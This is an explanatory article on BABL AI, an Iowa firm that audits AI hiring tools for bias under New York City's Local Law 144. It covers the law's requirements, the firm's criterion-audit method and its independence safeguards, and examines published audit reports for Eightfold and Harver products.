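# BABL AI: bias audits, audit method and auditor training

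## The firm and the New York law behind its audits

BABL AI is a small company in Iowa City, Iowa, that audits artificial intelligence systems and trains people to audit them. People in the industry call this work AI assurance. An outside party checks a system against a law or published standard and reports the result, so that people who cannot inspect the system themselves have some basis for judging it. The firm specialises in hiring software, in large part because of New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which forbids employers to use certain hiring tools unless they have had an independent bias audit within the past year.

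### The firm

BABL AI dates from 2018, according to *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (Brown, 2026), by its founder and chief executive, the astrophysicist Shea Brown. He teaches physics and astrophysics at the University of Iowa, and has a doctorate from the University of Minnesota according to *Shea Brown*, a profile on the site of ForHumanity, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. In the podcast interview *Algorithmic Auditing... it's Not Rocket Science, it's Astrophysics*, Gutu traces the company to Brown's realisation that examples of bias in AI were everywhere.

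BABL AI's *About Us* page lists 23 people, four of whom have the title AI Auditor. The list includes senior advisors and consultants as well as officers and a general counsel, so it is not a staff headcount.

BABL AI sells audits, courses and advisory services. Brown warns that people will doubt the credibility of an audit if the auditor also consults for the vendor, so a company that does both has to keep the two sets of clients apart. In April 2024, the firm won first place in its division of a University of Iowa start-up contest. The Gazette's *AI audit idea wins top prize at UI innovation challenge* (2024) reports that the prize was $25,000, out of $135,000 shared among 29 start-ups. The prize was for the business, so it is only weak evidence of the quality of the audits.

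Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan, two philosophers at the same university, developed the audit method with Brown. Davidovic, a co-founder of the firm and its chief ethics officer, is an associate professor there and a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, according to the University of Iowa's *Articles from January 2026* (2026). Hasan, a senior advisor to the firm, works mainly in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and the University of Iowa's *Ali Hasan* page mentions recent work on ethical and epistemological issues in AI. They presented the method with Brown and three other co-authors at an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls it the criterion audit and uses Local Law 144 as its worked example.

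### Which tools the law covers

The City Council passed the law on 10 November 2021, and it took effect without the mayor's signature. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog, describes it as the first of its kind in the country. The statute, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), is only four pages long. Most of the practical detail comes from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. The department went through two drafts and two rounds of public comment before issuing its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

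The law applies to automated employment decision tools, or AEDTs. An AEDT is a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that issues a score, classification or recommendation and an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The law excludes spreadsheets, calculators, junk mail filters and similar tools.

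Whether the law applies depends largely on the words "substantially assist", which DCWP read narrowly. A tool meets the test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law therefore covers a company that rejects applicants on a résumé score alone, but not one that uses the same software, gives the score and an interview rating equal weight, and never lets the score override the recruiter.

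Whether the law covers a product therefore depends on how an employer uses it. BABL AI's sales page for the service, *NYC Bias Audit*, gives applicant tracking systems, screening chatbots and video interview platforms as examples of AEDTs, but each counts as an AEDT only when an employer uses it in one of the ways just described.

For the rule to apply, a computer must also at least partly choose the inputs and the importance of each, so a formula does not count if a person set all its weights by hand. The rule defines a "candidate" as someone who has applied for a specific position, which excludes software that searches for people to invite. A tool that only picks whom to interview still needs an audit, even though it does not make the final decision.

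### Who owes the audit

This law places the duty on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not on the vendor that builds or sells it. Vendors still buy many of the audits because their customers ask for them, and Brown wrote his explainer mainly for vendors. The city expected vendors to be involved. In one of the rule's examples, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor records it has collected from several employers.

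Whether an employer can rely on such an audit depends on the data. DCWP calls first for historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, and allows an auditor to pool them across employers. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' records only if it has also given the auditor its own records or has never used the tool.

An employer may rely on test data, the rule's term for anything other than historical data, when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule doesn't set a numerical threshold for that phrase. If an audit uses test data, the published summary must explain why the auditor did not use historical data and where the test data came from.

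In one of the rule's examples, an employment agency has used a tool for six months, relying on a ten-month-old audit based on test data. It will need a new audit once that one is a year old, but its six months of records are too few to support it. It can add those records to a pooled audit or use test data again. In another example, an employer with three years of ample records must use real records rather than test data.

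Brown's short answer to employers who ask whether a vendor's audit covers them is "Generally, no." That is right for an employer that has used the tool but hasn't contributed its records to the audit. But it is too strict for an employer new to the tool, which has no records to contribute and may rely on the vendor's audit at first.

The rule requires the auditor to be a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement. It disqualifies anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, has an employment relationship with the vendor or the employer or a material financial interest in either. It does not require a licence, qualification or training.

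### Selection rate, scoring rate and impact ratio

For a tool that decides who advances, the auditor must calculate each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group that the tool moves forward. If the tool instead assigns people to classes, such as leadership styles, the rate is the share of the group placed in a given class. The auditor must then calculate each group's impact ratio by dividing its rate by the highest rate of any group.

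If 100 women and 100 men apply, and 30 women and 40 men advance, the selection rates are 0.30 for women and 0.40 for men. Men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1.00, and the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

The auditor does this once for sex, once for race and ethnicity, and once for the combinations of the two, such as Asian women or Black men. DCWP illustrates the result with an imaginary résumé screener. Its figures for race and ethnicity, from the highest ratio to the lowest, are these:

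| Group | Impact ratio | Selection rate | People selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 52% | 412 of 797 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.97 | 50% | 204 of 408 |
| Asian | 0.95 | 49% | 302 of 616 |
| Two or more races | 0.87 | 45% | 96 of 213 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.85 | 44% | 52 of 119 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 0.85 | 44% | 18 of 41 |
| Black or African American | 0.84 | 44% | 170 of 390 |

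The combined groups are smaller, so each selection changes their ratios more. The lowest ratio in the example is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. To allow for this, the rule lets an auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do, but the summary must justify the omission and still give the group's size and selection rate. The summary must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, 250 in this example, because the calculation excludes them.

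Many tools produce a score and let the employer set the cut-off, so the auditor has no selections to count. Instead, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and then calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above that median. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate the impact ratio by the same division.

The median makes different tools easy to compare, but it doesn't show how scores are distributed above it. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, which means perfect parity. The audit would report the same ratio even if the twenty highest scores all belonged to men and the employer interviewed only those twenty people, leaving no woman with an interview.

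### No passing mark

In the first example above, women had an impact ratio of 0.75. This is below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in US employment practice under which a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Brown adds that a ratio below 0.8 is not automatically a violation.

A low ratio does not in itself violate Local Law 144. The law prohibits using an AEDT without a recent audit and a published summary, but neither the statute nor the rule sets a minimum ratio. This is clear from DCWP's second example, an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants have a ratio of 0.58, Asian applicants 0.65 and Asian women 0.33. DCWP attaches no consequence to these results, and an employer could post them and keep using the tool.

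A biased tool may still violate other laws. New York City expressly preserved candidates' right to sue and the powers of the city's human rights commission, and a published ratio of 0.33 would greatly help a plaintiff's lawyer. Any pressure Local Law 144 creates against biased tools comes from this kind of legal risk.

The required audit is also narrow. It covers only sex and race/ethnicity, so a tool that marked down every applicant over fifty, or every applicant with a disability, could still have ratios near 1.00. The auditor does not have to check whether the scores predict job performance. These are minimum requirements, and an auditor may go further.

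The four-fifths rule and the categories used in the audits both come from federal agencies, and both are now in doubt. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind its part of those guidelines. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the agency projected final action for November. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has since gone to the White House for review. Repeal would not change the city's calculations, which are set out in its own rule.

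Local Law 144 takes its categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the federal government. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the filing requirement. The city's law refers to the categories that employers are "required" to report, and neither the law nor the rule provides for employers no longer having to report any.

### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using a tool, the employer must post the date of the latest audit and a summary of its results on the employment section of its website. The summary covers the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the impact ratios. The employer must also give the date it began using the tool. It can meet these requirements by linking to another site, so a vendor can host one summary for all its customers. The posting must stay up for at least six months after the employer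 last uses the tool.

Employers must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that they will use an AEDT, and of the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the website or in the job posting is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but the rule explicitly does not oblige the employer to agree. Summaries of the law tend to overstate this requirement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions a right to "opt out", and BABL AI tells clients that candidates must have the option of an alternative assessment.

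Penalties run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to give a candidate the required notice. An employer that used an unaudited tool on thirty days would owe at most $44,000 for the missing audit alone ($500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other twenty-nine).

The statute took effect on 1 January 2023, the date still listed on BABL AI's sales page. Enforcement did not begin until 5 July 2023, the effective date listed in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. DLA Piper reports that New York's state comptroller has since judged enforcement "ineffective".

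## How a BABL AI audit works

BABL AI designed its Local Law 144 audit so that the vendor tests its own hiring tool and BABL AI's auditors check the evidence against a published list of conditions. The method grew out of a broader proposal that covered many kinds of algorithms and ethical harms but did not produce a pass or fail result.

### The 2021 proposal

*The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) defines an ethical audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative effects on people's rights and interests, and of what causes those effects. The auditor starts with the purpose of the audit and the setting in which people use the algorithm, because the same software can do different amounts of harm in different settings. The harm from a loan-risk tool, for instance, may depend more on how a loan officer uses the score than on the tool's statistics.

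The auditor then lists the interests that the algorithm might threaten. For software that grades essays, those with interests at stake include students, parents, teachers, the school and the vendor. A separate list contains ethically important features of the algorithm, called metrics. The thirteen proposed metrics are grouped under bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access.

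A relevancy matrix connects the two lists. For each interest and each metric, the auditor asks how much a poor performance on the metric would threaten the interest. The authors fill in four cells for a student whose essays a computer grades:

| Student's interest | Societal bias | Transparency of data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium |

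The auditor also scores the algorithm on each metric. A low score in a high-relevance cell of the matrix indicates a likely harm. For example, if the school never tells students what happens to their essays, the matrix shows a threat to their privacy. The method is designed so that one team can judge relevance while another tests the algorithm, partly to avoid counting the same problem twice.

Brown and colleagues called this a sketch that needed more work before anyone could use it. It had no scoring rubrics, and it set aside the question of who should do the auditing. It also produced pairs of scores rather than a verdict. Lam and colleagues, whose definition the firm later adopted, hold that an audit must reach a definite outcome that others can act on. By that definition, the method was closer to a risk assessment than to an audit. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*,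 however, finds no settled understanding of what an "algorithmic audit" is.

### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues define a criterion audit as an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", meaning a law or a standard. The criteria are conditions that an auditor can verify or observe. A system complies only if it satisfies all of them.

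The definition has four conditions. The criteria must be standardised and public, so that readers know what the auditor looked for. The audit must measure compliance with a particular framework, which keeps it narrow enough to compare with other audits. Auditors must have standardised training and accreditation and follow a professional code. The results must be at least partly public, though the auditee may protect its trade secrets. The training condition was still an aspiration when the paper came out, and its authors concede that auditors learned largely on the job.

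The audit itself has five steps:

1. The auditor scopes the system, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn how it works and whether the auditee has tested it for bias.
2. The auditee submits documents for each criterion. The auditor may ask for more, and forms a first opinion on the assumption that the documents are true.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by examining official communication logs or watching the auditee repeat a calculation, and forms a final opinion.
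4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The auditee may see it first to correct errors of fact.
5. The system receives a certificate that states whether it passed or failed.

BABL AI's practice seems to differ on the last two steps. Its *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) describes a final phase in which the auditor drafts the report and certifies the algorithm "if the auditee is determined to pass". A report from July 2025 has the same wording. If the firm follows this procedure, the public sees only the audits that passed and cannot tell how hard the audit is to pass.

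A typical engagement takes five to eight weeks from start to final report, according to Brown. BABL AI allows for "resubmission of unsatisfactory documentation", according to its services page, *AI Audits*, so the auditee may already have fixed its weakest evidence by the time the auditors write their opinion.

### What the auditee must show

The 2024 criteria for Local Law 144 fall into three groups:

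| Group | Number of criteria | What the auditee must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 8 | Define the tool, the data, the demographic groups and the favourable outcome; report impact ratios, their uncertainty and, for selection rates, statistical significance |
| Governance | 3 | Name a person or committee accountable for bias risks, define its duties and show that it has carried them out |
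| Risk assessment | 3 | Complete a risk assessment, identify the risks of bias and evaluate them |

The law requires only part of the first group. Lam and colleagues added governance and risk assessment because they doubted that anyone could rely on the numbers without them. A vendor makes many choices in calculating an impact ratio, and one that has never considered how its tool might cause harm may well measure the wrong thing. Lam and colleagues also report from their own audits that companies rarely reduce such risks effectively unless somebody is responsible for them. The accountable person or committee must therefore have influence over changes to the product.

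The additions make the audit more demanding, but they set no maximum level of bias. A tool can still pass if a group's impact ratio is below 0.8, as long as the auditee supplies a justification. The firm's reports define a justification as a compelling reason with "normative force", not just an explanation. However, the criteria the firm used in July 2025 require only a justification "based on the potential sources" of the low ratio, which a vendor could meet by explaining where the gap came from without defending it. A pass therefore means that the vendor tested, explained and managed bias in the required way. The reports say that the audit does not certify a model as "bias-free".

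The 2025 revision merged the eight disparate impact criteria into five and made the risk assessment more specific. For each risk, the vendor must now describe what could go wrong and who might suffer, which keeps the 2021 proposal's concern with stakeholders. The vendor must also score the risk's severity and probability, give it a priority, and list its source and the controls on it. The vendor may enter "unknown" for the source or the controls, so an uncontrolled risk does not by itself cause a failure.

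### From a demand to a judgement

A selection rate depends on what counts as being selected, which the firm calls the "positive outcome". The 2024 criteria require the auditee to justify its choice of positive outcome and any cut-off score that outcome depends on. The auditor, who needs experience in data science and bias testing, decides whether the choice is appropriate. For instance, the auditor might have to consider whether interview rates or hiring rates better reflect what the tool does.

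In July 2025, BABL AI reported on Harver's Soft Skills Platform, which assesses candidates through games and places each in one of three tiers: Do Not Recommend, Recommend or Highly Recommend. Harver counted a score above the 50th percentile as the positive outcome because that is the default threshold for Recommend, and BABL AI found that Harver met the criterion. The report is reproduced in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*.

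This is a sensible choice for an employer that considers everyone in the top two tiers. But an employer that interviews only Highly Recommended candidates applies a higher cut-off, which could produce different ratios. The scoring bands are also adjustable, so the report states which setting Harver tested. It doesn't include Harver's justification or the auditors' reasons for accepting it. Readers can compare the choice with the audit's requirement, but they have to trust BABL AI's judgement that the choice was good enough.

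Some passes also rest on weaker evidence than others. In the HackerRank audit, the company had no demographic data from real use and tested its system on a public collection of photographs instead. BABL AI attached a note explaining that "Minor Qualification" means the evidence is minimally sufficient and has significant limitations. It also opened the report with a warning about the data, but the summary of conclusions shows a plain "PASS" in every row.

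The three groups of criteria are also meant to inform one another on the choice of outcome. Lam and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that displays its ranking over several pages. In its risk assessment, the vendor notes that recruiters are much more likely to contact people on page one. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the disparate impact analysis, who can then ask whether the vendor's metric accounts for page one.

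Scoring rates can miss this problem because they count everyone above the median the same way. Suppose the vendor instead counts appearing on page one as the positive outcome, and the tool ranks 100 men and 100 women. If page one shows 15 men and 5 women, the selection rates are 0.15 and 0.05, and the impact ratio for women is 0.33. But the vendor writes the risk assessment, so if the vendor leaves out the page-one problem, the auditors have to find it themselves during scoping or interviews.

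### Who should run the tests

The criteria assume indirect verification, in which the vendor calculates the rates and ratios and the auditor checks them. In a direct assessment, the auditor gets access to the system and runs the tests. BABL AI now sells both, using the accounting terms "attestation engagement" for the first and "direct engagement" for the second.

Lam and colleagues favoured indirect verification because it is efficient, especially when a company's internal auditors already produce the necessary documents. They also thought it might protect impartiality, since auditors who run a test themselves may lack the "critical distance" to judge whether they ran it well. They accepted that direct assessment may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

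Two years later, Brown, a co-author, described the direct engagement as "the more thorough path" and the one vendors generally need to convince a regulator or a large customer. The two positions are compatible, because one concerns the auditor's impartiality and the other the strength of the evidence. For most readers of an audit, though, the evidence is the bigger worry, because a vendor with a product to sell has a strong reason to want good numbers. An auditor's reluctance to find fault with its own testing matters less, and a second reviewer inside the firm can reduce it.

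A third arrangement would meet both concerns. Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that a separate technical firm can do the measuring. An independent auditor would then check work that neither it nor the vendor had done, but someone would have to pay for two firms.

### What the firm borrows from accountants

The terms "attestation" and "direct" come from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' national edition, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), covers assurance engagements other than audits or reviews of historical financial information. Accounting firms use the standard for this other work, so Brown is misleading in one passage that calls it the same standard that financial auditors use.

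BABL AI also takes its level of assurance from the standard. It offers reasonable assurance, which requires enough evidence for a positive opinion and which the firm describes as high but not a guarantee. An auditor who gives limited assurance does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on it.

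The standard also requires suitable criteria, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable ones, but does not supply them. Brown regards the shortage of established criteria for how AI systems should behave as the central problem in AI assurance, because auditors have to develop their own and decide whether they are suitable. BABL AI wrote the criteria for the audits it sells, though it publishes them, which lets outsiders object. Brown also acknowledges that nobody has settled how many outputs an auditor should sample when a system's answers vary between runs.

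It is less clear how fully the firm follows ISAE 3000. Its 2024 and 2025 reports refer to an "absence of generally accepted standards" for auditing algorithms, and claim only to follow the standard's guidelines on assurance reports "where applicable". By April 2026 Brown was making the much stronger claim that the firm conducts its engagements under ISAE 3000. Non-accountants may make that claim, but the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text presupposes ethical rules and quality control at least as demanding as the profession's own. The two reports cite rules on independence but name no standard for quality control within the firm. The standard's detailed requirements are also written for attestation engagements, so an auditor has to adapt them for the direct engagements that Brown considers more thorough. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, the accountant Danielle Supkis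 Cheek warns that "assurance" is itself in many cases a regulated term.

To handle evidence, BABL AI uses *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The standard requires evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. More evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, which supports Brown's preference for direct engagements.

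The standard also shows the limits of indirect verification. BABL AI's reports list inspecting documents, interviewing employees, observing some of the vendor's analysis and inspecting samples of its data. These are all recognised procedures, but under AS 1105 an interview alone is never enough, and an observation is evidence only about the moment it takes place. Lam and colleagues suggest that an auditor might observe the "re-performance" of a calculation. The PCAOB uses "reperformance" to mean that the auditor carries out the procedure independently, so watching the vendor repeat it is only observation. The firm's list is not exhaustive, so its auditors may do more.

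Missing data are harder to catch than incorrect data, because every record in the auditor's sample could be correct even if a vendor left out the one customer whose applicants had the worst ratios. Under AS 1105, auditors should test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it.

### Payment, lenient auditors and concealment

BABL AI acknowledges that its procedures might not catch such a vendor. In *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, its case study on the British government's website, the firm says that "companies can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" in ways its auditors cannot detect. It focuses its procedures where it thinks misstatements are most likely, which lowers the risk of missing them.

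An auditor also has to be willing to report what it finds, and here the organization being audited pays the auditor. Lam and colleagues accept this arrangement, which is also used in financial auditing, provided that there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. BABL AI states in its reports that its fee is for the assessment and does not depend on the decision. This removes the most direct incentive to pass a client, but an auditor that fails a client may still lose repeat business. The law requires a new audit every year, and Brown himself describes the relationship with the auditor as "an ongoing compliance partnership".

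The client can also look for a more lenient auditor from the start, a practice known as opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues write that little or nothing prevents auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible, and that an auditor with strict independence rules takes a business risk. For example, BABL AI's criteria cover risk assessment and accountability for bias, but a vendor with neither could hire a competitor that only calculates the ratios, and its customers could still comply with Local Law 144. Lam and colleagues list possible remedies, including legal liability for false assurance, a ban on selling other services to audit clients, and letting the government choose the auditor, but no auditor can impose these on its competitors.

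The authors also note that a criterion audit can only be as good as the law behind it, and that New York's law does not require anyone to correct a biased tool. They warn that narrow rules can turn the audit into a checklist and that companies may study the published criteria to game them, though the authors do not expect this soon. They disclose that they all work for the firm and that it has a business interest in the spread of audits.

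### Help before the audit

BABL AI first asks a prospective client questions to find out whether it has tested its tool well enough to qualify for an audit. If the client has not, the firm provides guidance, according to the BABL AI case study. On its services page, BABL AI also promises to help clients understand "how to test the various selection rates and impact ratios" and to help them "at every stage".

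An auditor can explain that the city's rule defines a scoring rate by the median without compromising its judgement, since anyone can read the rule. But if the auditor advised a vendor to use the 50th percentile as its cut-off and later had to decide whether that cut-off was appropriate, it would be judging its own advice. The audit would then lose the critical distance that was supposed to be an advantage of indirect verification. Neither description states how the firm separates explanation from advice of this kind.

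The city's rule probably permits such guidance, since advice on testing is not obviously part of using, developing or distributing the tool. The firm's professional standards are stricter, because ISAE 3000 treats consulting as a different kind of work from assurance. BABL AI also sells preparation for other rules. For the EU's AI Act, it offers to write a client's action plan and serve as the client's "dedicated internal audit partner". Doing this for a company it also audits would be hard to reconcile with Brown's warning about auditors who consult for the vendor.

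The firm's stated safeguards are its fee policy, its published criteria, its auditors' commitment to professional scepticism, and a commitment to the independence rules of ForHumanity and of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the US law on auditors of listed companies. The firm follows Sarbanes–Oxley voluntarily, because the law does not cover audits of hiring tools. Of these safeguards, an outsider can check only the criteria by reading a report. A buyer who wants more assurance could ask what advice the firm gave the vendor before the audit, and whether the same people gave the advice and wrote the opinion.

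## What its published bias audits show

BABL AI's clients, and the employers who buy from them, post the firm's audit reports on their own websites. The reports share a title and layout, and include enough numbers for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic. Several cover products from Eightfold, a hiring software company in Santa Clara, California. The 2025 report on its Matching Model uses millions of real applications, and the 2026 report on its AI Interviewer relies partly on simulated interviews.

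### Eightfold's Matching Model

The Matching Model scores how well a candidate's skills and experience match a job's requirements, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Recruiters may use the scores to rank applicants. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for the model, dated 21 March, uses applications from January 2023 to December 2024. Eightfold ran the tests and BABL AI checked the evidence. The figures are for applications rather than people, since one person may apply for several jobs.

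| Group | Printed impact ratio | Scoring rate | Applications (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.000 | 0.624 | 9,536 |
| Men | 0.932 | 0.599 | 11,928 |
| Two or more races | 1.000 | 0.672 | 891 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 0.998 | 0.670 | 129 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.997 | 0.670 | 55 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.996 | 0.669 | 2,602 |
| White | 0.989 | 0.664 | 5,904 |
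| Black or African American | 0.989 | 0.664 | 2,369 |
| Asian | 0.957 | 0.643 | 4,286 |

The lowest ratio for a combined group is 0.907, for Asian women. All the ratios are well above 0.8, and the model passed all three parts of the audit. However, Eightfold tested it without any specific calibration of the job requirements. Employers can calibrate these requirements, and the results may not hold for those that do.

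Two years earlier, the gaps by race and among the combined groups were wider, but the gap between men and women was narrower. In BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) for the same model, white applicants had the lowest ratio by race, 0.881, and white women had the lowest combined ratio, 0.830. A separate company, TruEra, ran those tests. Brown later described this three-party arrangement as an option, and Eightfold had dropped it by 2025.

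The 2025 table leaves out most of the applications. Gender was unknown for 53,235,349 (about 71%), and race or ethnicity for 60,263,080 (about 79%). The table reliably describes the omitted applications only if they score much like the included ones. For example, if men and women each sent half of the applications of unknown gender, and 50% of the women's but only 35% of the men's scored above the median, the ratio for men across all applications would be about 0.80.

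BABL AI at least publishes these counts. The 2023 report excluded applications of unknown gender or race but did not state how many there were, although the city's rule requires that number.

### Checking the table against itself

The printed impact ratio for men, 0.932, doesn't match the printed rates. Dividing 0.599 by 0.624 gives 0.960, and rounding in the rates could only move the result between 0.958 and 0.962. Both ratios are well above 0.8, so the discrepancy doesn't change how the result compares with the four-fifths rule. But BABL AI's own criteria require impact ratios to be calculated accurately, and it passed this calculation.

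The counts of missing data contain a second error. The report gives 50,852,137 applications with "at least" an unknown gender or an unknown race, but that count should include all 53,235,349 applications of unknown gender. The known and unknown applications also add up to 74.7 million for gender, 76.5 million for race and 64.4 million for the combined groups, although all three totals should describe the same set of applications.

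BABL AI defines the scoring rate as the share of a group scoring above the median, and the printed rates put 61% of the 21.5 million applications of known gender above it. At most half of a set of scores can be above the set's median, so if the definition is correct, the median can't have come from these applications alone. The rates are possible if the median came from all 74.7 million applications, but then at most 46% of those of unknown gender scored above it. That would be clearly worse than the applications in the table, so the table would be a poor guide to them.

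This report is version 1.0. The trading firm Jump Trading hosts a copy of BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) with the same version number and figures, including the errors. The audit pools records from Eightfold's customers without naming them, so an applicant to Jump Trading cannot tell how many of the applications in the audit, if any, were made to that firm.

### Eightfold's AI Interviewer

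The AI Interviewer replaces a screening interview with a conversation run by a large language model. The model writes questions based on the job description, a feedback form and the candidate's résumé. Software reads them aloud and transcribes the spoken answers, and the model asks a follow-up if an answer seems incomplete. A second language model scores the transcript from 0 to 5 on each of several criteria, and hiring managers see only the average.

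BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) for this product, dated 29 June, uses real interviews from 2025 for gender. The scoring rate was 0.754 for the 1,250 men and 0.747 for the 395 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.990. Another 1,235 candidates were of unknown gender. Eightfold also tested for age, which the law doesn't require. Candidates under 40 had a ratio of 0.902 against those over 40, but the older group had only 121 people and Eightfold inferred everyone's age. The report also lists disability, religion and six other characteristics under a heading that implies the analysis covered them, but gives no results for them.

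Eightfold had too little real data to test for racial bias, so it used synthetic interviews. A language model played candidates for Eightfold's most common roles, using twelve personas such as "competent", "anxious" and "evasive". A language model also generated names for each demographic group from a separate prompt, and the name was the only sign of the candidate's race. Each of the seven groups had 238 interviews. The scoring rates ranged from 0.651 for Native American or Alaska Native names to 0.676 for Black names, so the lowest ratio was 0.963.

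This design can detect whether a system scores the same kind of candidate differently because of a name, but not bias that comes from how real people speak or what their résumés contain. The product transcribes speech before scoring it. If the transcription made more mistakes with some accents, candidates with those accents might lose points, and a test based only on names would miss it.

BABL AI warns readers about this in an "emphasis of matter", a paragraph that auditors use to highlight something important. It explains that synthetic interviews may differ from real ones, which could lead to "covariate shift", meaning that the test inputs differ from those the system receives in use. It adds that the opinion "is not modified".

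The tool could still pass because the criteria concern how the vendor, Eightfold, tested it. Eightfold had to describe its data, justify them as relevant and representative, and acknowledge their limitations. The city's rule also allows test data when real data are too scarce. BABL AI therefore concluded that Eightfold's testing met the criteria, which is much weaker than a finding that race makes no difference to real candidates' scores. The conclusions list four passes and do not mention synthetic data.

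### How much chance could change the ratios

The ratio of 0.963 reflects a difference of only six interviews: 155 out of 238 for Native American names and 161 out of 238 for Black names. A standard approximation shows how far chance alone could move it. If two groups of size *n* have rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the natural logarithm of their ratio is:

√[(1 − *p*₁)/(*n p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n p*₂)]

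With rates of 0.651 and 0.676 and 238 interviews in each group, the standard error of the log ratio is about 0.065, which gives a 95% range for the ratio of about 0.85 to 1.09. The combined groups, such as Asian women, have only 119 interviews each. Their lowest ratio is 0.939, with a 95% range of about 0.78 to 1.12, so the true ratio could be slightly below 0.8.

The calculation assumes that the interviews are independent, that the median is fixed, and that someone chose the two groups before seeing the results. None of these assumptions holds exactly. Interviews that share a persona or a job will resemble one another, which could make the true range wider, or narrower if Eightfold used the same mix of personas and jobs for every group. Comparing the lowest of seven groups with the highest also exaggerates the gap. The range accounts only for chance, not for the difference between a language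 model and a human candidate.

BABL AI's criteria require the vendor to submit an uncertainty analysis, but the published report doesn't include one. Readers see ratios to three decimal places with no indication that even the second is unreliable.

### Scores equal to the median

The AI Interviewer audit counts candidates who score "at or above" the median. The city's rule counts only those above it, and the report's own glossary repeats the city's definition. The choice matters when many candidates have exactly the median score, as in this invented example:

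| Group | Above the median | At the median | Below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 42 | 28 |

If the auditor counts everyone at or above the median, the rates are 75% for group A and 72% for group B, and the impact ratio is 72/75 = 0.96. If the auditor follows the rule, the same scores give rates of 40% and 30% and a ratio of 0.75, which is below four-fifths.

Ties were common in Eightfold's data. According to the age table, about 73% of its 2,880 real candidates scored at or above the median. If the median came from those candidates, more than a fifth of them scored exactly at it, because no more than half can score above it. The report doesn't give the number at the median for each group, so outsiders can't recalculate the ratios as the rule defines them, and those ratios might be higher or lower than the printed ones.

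In 2024, BABL AI required vendors that used scoring rates to count scores above the median. The current criteria require them only to define the rate "as applied in the analysis". Eightfold did so and passed with a measure that differs from the one in the city's rule and would not have met the 2024 requirement.

### Other vendors

Harver, which sells candidate assessments, has the only ratio below 0.8 among these audits. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for the Harver Platform, dated 4 November, covers 285 candidates. The tool recommended all eight Asian men and six of the eight men of two or more races, which gave the second group a ratio of 0.750. One more recommendation would have raised that ratio to 0.875, so it is very weak evidence of bias. Harver still had to justify the ratio to BABL AI, which passed the company on this criterion, but the report doesn't include the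 justification.

The Harver Platform recommended 85.0% of women and 92.6% of men, a ratio of 0.918. It declined to recommend 15.0% of women and 7.4% of men, so women were turned down at about twice the rate. When a tool recommends nearly everyone, the ratio of selection rates can stay close to 1 even if one group is turned down far more often. Only 35 people fell below the cut-off, so chance could explain this gap.

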